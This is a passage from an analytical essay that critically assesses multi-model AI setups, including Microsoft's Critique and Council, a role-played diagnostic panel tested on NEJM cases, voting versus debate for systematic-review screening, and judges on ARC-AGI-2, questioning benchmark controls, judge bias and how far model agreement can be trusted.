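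Even this comparison does not separate the effect of using a second model from the effect of reviewing the draft again. Microsoft's notice to administrators, *Auto Critique and Model Council features in Researcher (Frontier program)* (2026), describes Critique as "a second reasoning pass", and the blog post reports no test in which the first model revised its own draft. Several small models in the debate experiments improved when they revised alone, so some of Critique's gain might be possible without a second model.

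#### The choice of judge

Microsoft ran the test itself and used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the judge. Models tend to overrate answers from related models, which could have favoured Researcher over a system that runs on Claude. Zhong and colleagues graded the same reports with three judges:

| System | Gemini 3 Pro as judge | GPT-5.2 as judge | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity with Opus 4.6 | 70.5 | 50.4 | 75.5 |
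| Opus 4.6 with search and code | 59.8 | 42.7 | 70.1 |
| OpenAI Deep Research (o3) | 52.1 | 31.7 | 49.4 |
| Opus 4.5 with search and code | 46.7 | 31.9 | 58.7 |

Zhong and colleagues call the ranking stable, which is true of the four best systems. Further down, the order depends on the judge. For example, o3 leads Opus 4.5 by 5 points under the Gemini judge but trails it by 9 under the Claude judge. The size of a lead also varies. Perplexity's lead over Opus 4.6 ranges from 5.4 to 10.7 points across judges, so Microsoft's 7.0-point lead might have been noticeably larger or smaller under another judge. GPT-5.2 was the strictest of the three judges, but it could still favor some systems over others.

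Other companies' results have the same problem as Microsoft's. Perplexity's system came first in a paper with Perplexity authors. Steel.dev warns that the top entries on its DRACO leaderboard were reported by the companies themselves, and that an Anthropic judge model graded the Anthropic models among them.

The improvement in presentation could also make the remaining errors more convincing if a revision improves the prose more than the facts. In a commentary on DRACO, Harvard D3 points out that non-specialists find errors hardest to detect in polished output.

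### Five doctors played by one model

Another Microsoft team built a research system for medical diagnosis and tested it on 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*). The system first sees two or three sentences about the patient, and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A separate model with the full case file answers the requests, inventing plausible results for tests that the published article does not mention. Each visit costs $300, and each test has a price from a large American health system.

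A single model plays five doctors:

- One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses.
- One chooses tests that would best distinguish between them.
- A challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis.
- One argues for cheaper tests.
- One checks the panel's work for consistency.

This is closer to a structured prompt than to an ensemble of different models. The results with OpenAI's o3 were:

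| Version | Accuracy | Cost of tests and visits per case |
|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Panel with a budget | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| Panel without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The panel's clearest benefit with o3 is lower cost. With a budget, it spent 69% less than o3 alone and solved about four more cases out of 304. Without a budget, it solved about ten more, but that gain was not statistically significant, whereas the saving was. But the prompt for o3 alone included an instruction to order enough tests to reach a diagnosis and nothing about cost. Simply telling o3 to avoid expensive tests might have produced some of the same saving.

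The most accurate version runs several panels independently, and a final panel chooses among their diagnoses. Nori and colleagues found that it solved about 21 more cases than a single run of o3 but cost only 8% less. Comparing it with several runs of o3, with a final panel choosing among their diagnoses in the same way, would have been a better test of whether the roles matter.

Weaker models gained more from the panel. Accuracy rose by an average of 11 points across the models tested. The gain from a single panel was significant for every model except o3 and o4-mini, which both reason at length before answering. Similarly, much of the apparent benefit of multi-agent debate disappeared once the single model had a good prompt.

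Nori and colleagues also examined cases where the panel and o3 disagreed. In one, a patient hospitalised for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests for $3,431, and gave the wrong diagnosis. The panel considered poisons inside the hospital from the first round, asked the patient about hand sanitiser and confirmed the answer with a blood test, for a total of $795.

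They credit the challenger, among other roles, with making the panel look for contrary evidence. But in this case the idea came from the doctor who lists hypotheses. The versions they compared differ in budget, access to tests and number of panels, so the results do not show what would happen without the challenger.

The grading is better supported than in the DRACO tests. The judge was o3 itself, with instructions written by physicians, but the team's physicians also graded 56 of the system's diagnoses and 56 from human doctors. They disagreed with the judge on five of the 112, and in four of those the judge had been too strict.

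#### The comparison with physicians

Nori and colleagues also report that physicians were right on only 19.9% of the cases, at an average cost of $2,963. The physicians were 21 American and British generalists, 17 of them in primary care, who worked on the 56 most recent cases. They were not allowed to use search engines, language models or other online sources, because the cases are published online and a search could have revealed the answers.

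The comparison therefore tests generalists without their usual resources, on cases they would often refer to a specialist. It does not show how much better the system is than a doctor at work, who can look things up and ask colleagues. The cases also included no healthy patients or harmless conditions, so they cannot be used to measure how often the system would diagnose a serious disease in someone who does not have one.

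### Screening studies for medical reviews

University researchers Akinseloyin, Jiang and Palade (2026) compared voting, debate and a judge more directly in *Large language model-based multiagent collaboration for abstract screening toward automated systematic reviews*. A systematic review collects all the studies on a medical question, which can require reading thousands of abstracts to find the few that qualify. The researchers tested whether models could rank the relevant abstracts near the top, using 28 completed reviews with 66,622 documents.

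Three small models, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, answered whether each abstract met each of the review's criteria and gave their reasons. Software turned the answers into scores and ranked the abstracts. The researchers then combined the models in different ways:

- In the vote, the software averages the three models' scores.
- In the debate, each model reads the others' answers and reasons once and reconsiders.
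- In adjudication, a larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, reads all three answers. It either gives its own answer or grades the three, and the grades serve as weights.

Work saved is the share of reading that reviewers avoid by following the ranking instead of a random order, if they stop once they have found 95% of the relevant studies. The costs are the listed charges for running the models on all 28 reviews.

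| Method | Work saved, 8 reviews of diagnostic tests | Work saved, 20 reviews of treatments | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, the best single model | 52.9% | 48.1% | $13 |
| Vote | 68.0% | 60.6% | $111 |
| Vote after debate | 57.9% | 58.9% | $526 |
| Adjudicator's own answer | 55.0% | 51.7% | $1,613 |
| Adjudicator's grades as weights | 59.3% | 52.5% | $1,613 |

The plain vote saved the most work and was the cheapest way to combine the models. Unlike the vote on Colombian law, it also clearly beat the best single model, probably because these three models were closer in ability. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku together saved 57% of the work on the treatment reviews, even without the stronger Gemini model.

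The methods were closer on mean average precision, which is higher when a ranking places relevant abstracts earlier. The paper's abstract describes voting as the best method on this measure too, but in the detailed results the adjudicator's weighted ranking scored slightly higher on the diagnostic reviews (0.345 against 0.341). This difference means little because there were only eight reviews.

Debate mainly helped the weakest model, Claude 3 Haiku. On the treatment reviews, the work it saved rose from 43.0% to 59.9%, while the work GPT-4o mini saved fell slightly, from 46.4% to 44.9%. The models' rankings also became more alike, and Akinseloyin and colleagues think this is why voting after debate did worse than voting before it. The controlled experiments showed the same pattern on mathematics and exam questions.

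A change in scoring may also explain the drop. Before the debate, the software scored each answer together with the model's written reasons. After the debate, it scored only the final answer (positive, negative or neutral) and used stated confidence to break ties. A coarser score makes it harder to rank thousands of abstracts, so debate itself may not have caused all of the drop.

The savings are also theoretical, because reviewers do not know during screening how many relevant studies remain and so cannot tell when they have reached 95%. All four models are now old, and a single current model might rank the abstracts better than this ensemble did.

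### Judges that choose among puzzle solutions

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles rather than professional work, but one entry has enough published detail to compare a judge with a vote over the same answers. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has two guesses to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that scored 72.9% at $38.99 per task. This was the highest verified score when ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, announced it in February 2026. ARC Prize ran the system on puzzles that Land could not see, so the overall score was checked more independently than Microsoft's DRACO result.

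The system works in stages:

1. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 produce up to 29 solutions. Some work from grids written as numbers, some from pictures, and some write a program that transforms the grid.
2. If the first eight solutions agree strongly, the system skips the rest.
3. Three copies of GPT-5.2 each read all the solutions with their reasoning and pick the two that seem most likely to be right. They may also write a new one.
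4. The two grids with the most support from the judges become the final guesses.

The details come from Land's own run on the public puzzles, which have 167 test grids. Together, his figures imply these results:

| Method | Grids solved |
|---|---|
| Vote, submitting the two most common solutions | 120 |
| Judges choose among the solutions | 127 |
| Judges may also write a new solution | 128 |
| At least one solution is right | 144 |

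The judges solved seven more grids than the vote, a gain of 4 percentage points. On one grid, 12 solutions shared one wrong answer, 8 shared another, and only one solution was right. The solutions differed mainly in how they treated the edge of the grid, which the examples left open. The judges identified this difference and used the two guesses to cover both possibilities, which a vote cannot do because it ignores the reasons behind the answers.

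On 17 other grids, the judges passed over a correct solution. In one puzzle, the examples showed water flowing downwards, but only the test grid had walls. Most solutions ignored the walls. A few accounted for them, but a judge dismissed those as outliers. The judges saw the same examples as the solvers, so they had no extra evidence about which rule was intended.

The vote alone would have solved 72% of the grids. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting scored 52.9% for $1.90 per task, though that score is from the hidden puzzles. These results suggest that most of the system's advantage over a single model came from generating many solutions. GPT-5.2 wrote 21 of the 29 solutions, which makes much of the system one model sampled repeatedly. Land did not compare the system with 29 samples from GPT-5.2 alone.

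Changing the form of the puzzle may have helped more than adding other developers' models. Of the 130 grids for which the system produced all 29 solutions, 6 had a correct solution only from pictures, 7 only from programs and 2 only from text. Some of these solutions could be correct by chance.

A full run cost about $2,400, and Land did not rerun the system with individual parts removed. He also tuned it on the same public puzzles, so the seven-grid gain from the judges may be smaller on new ones. The paper is not peer-reviewed, and Land notes that newer single models had already narrowed the gap at a fraction of the cost.

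### Showing users where models agree

Land's system stopped early on 37 grids because its solutions agreed, and it solved 36 of them. On the other grid, every solution assumed that a colour key had the same meaning as in the examples, but the test grid reversed it. Early agreement was a good sign of correctness here partly because it occurred on the easy puzzles.

Some products show users where models agree. In Microsoft's Council, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model each write a full report, and a judge model summarises where they agree, where they differ and what only one of them found. According to Microsoft's help page, users can then choose a report, or combine the two, "with higher confidence". Microsoft limits the feature to customers in an early-access programme. The DRACO results are for Critique and do not cover Council.

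Perplexity launched a similar feature, Model Council, on 5 February 2026 for subscribers to its Max plan, according to Analytics Insight's *Perplexity Rolls Out Model Council to Compare AI Answers and Improve Trust*. CIOL, a technology news site, reports that three models answer the same question and another model combines their answers into one, marking agreements and disagreements. Model Council therefore tries to settle disagreements as well as list them, unlike Council. CIOL suggests that users can move faster when the models agree, but gives no accuracy figures.

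That advice is safe only if models rarely agree on a wrong answer to the user's own questions, and how often they do varies a great deal. Early agreement was right 97% of the time on Land's puzzles, while unanimous answers from three small models were right 83% of the time on hard exam questions. Two research reports can also agree because both models found the same mistaken web page, and using models from different developers would not help with that.

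Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that a user prefers one of two reports. It makes 100 claims, and the other report agrees with 80 of them. If 8 of those 80 claims and 10 of the other 20 are wrong, a user who checks only the disagreements can find at most 10 of the 18 errors. The summary also comes from a model, which may overlook a disagreement or describe two different claims as the same.

How often this misleads people depends on what they do with the summary. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people who saw each expert's answer still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Researchers could run a similar test of Council or Model Council by giving users reports with known errors, including some shared by all the models, and counting how many errors the users accept with and without the summary. Neither Microsoft's announcement nor the press accounts of Model Council include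 such a test.
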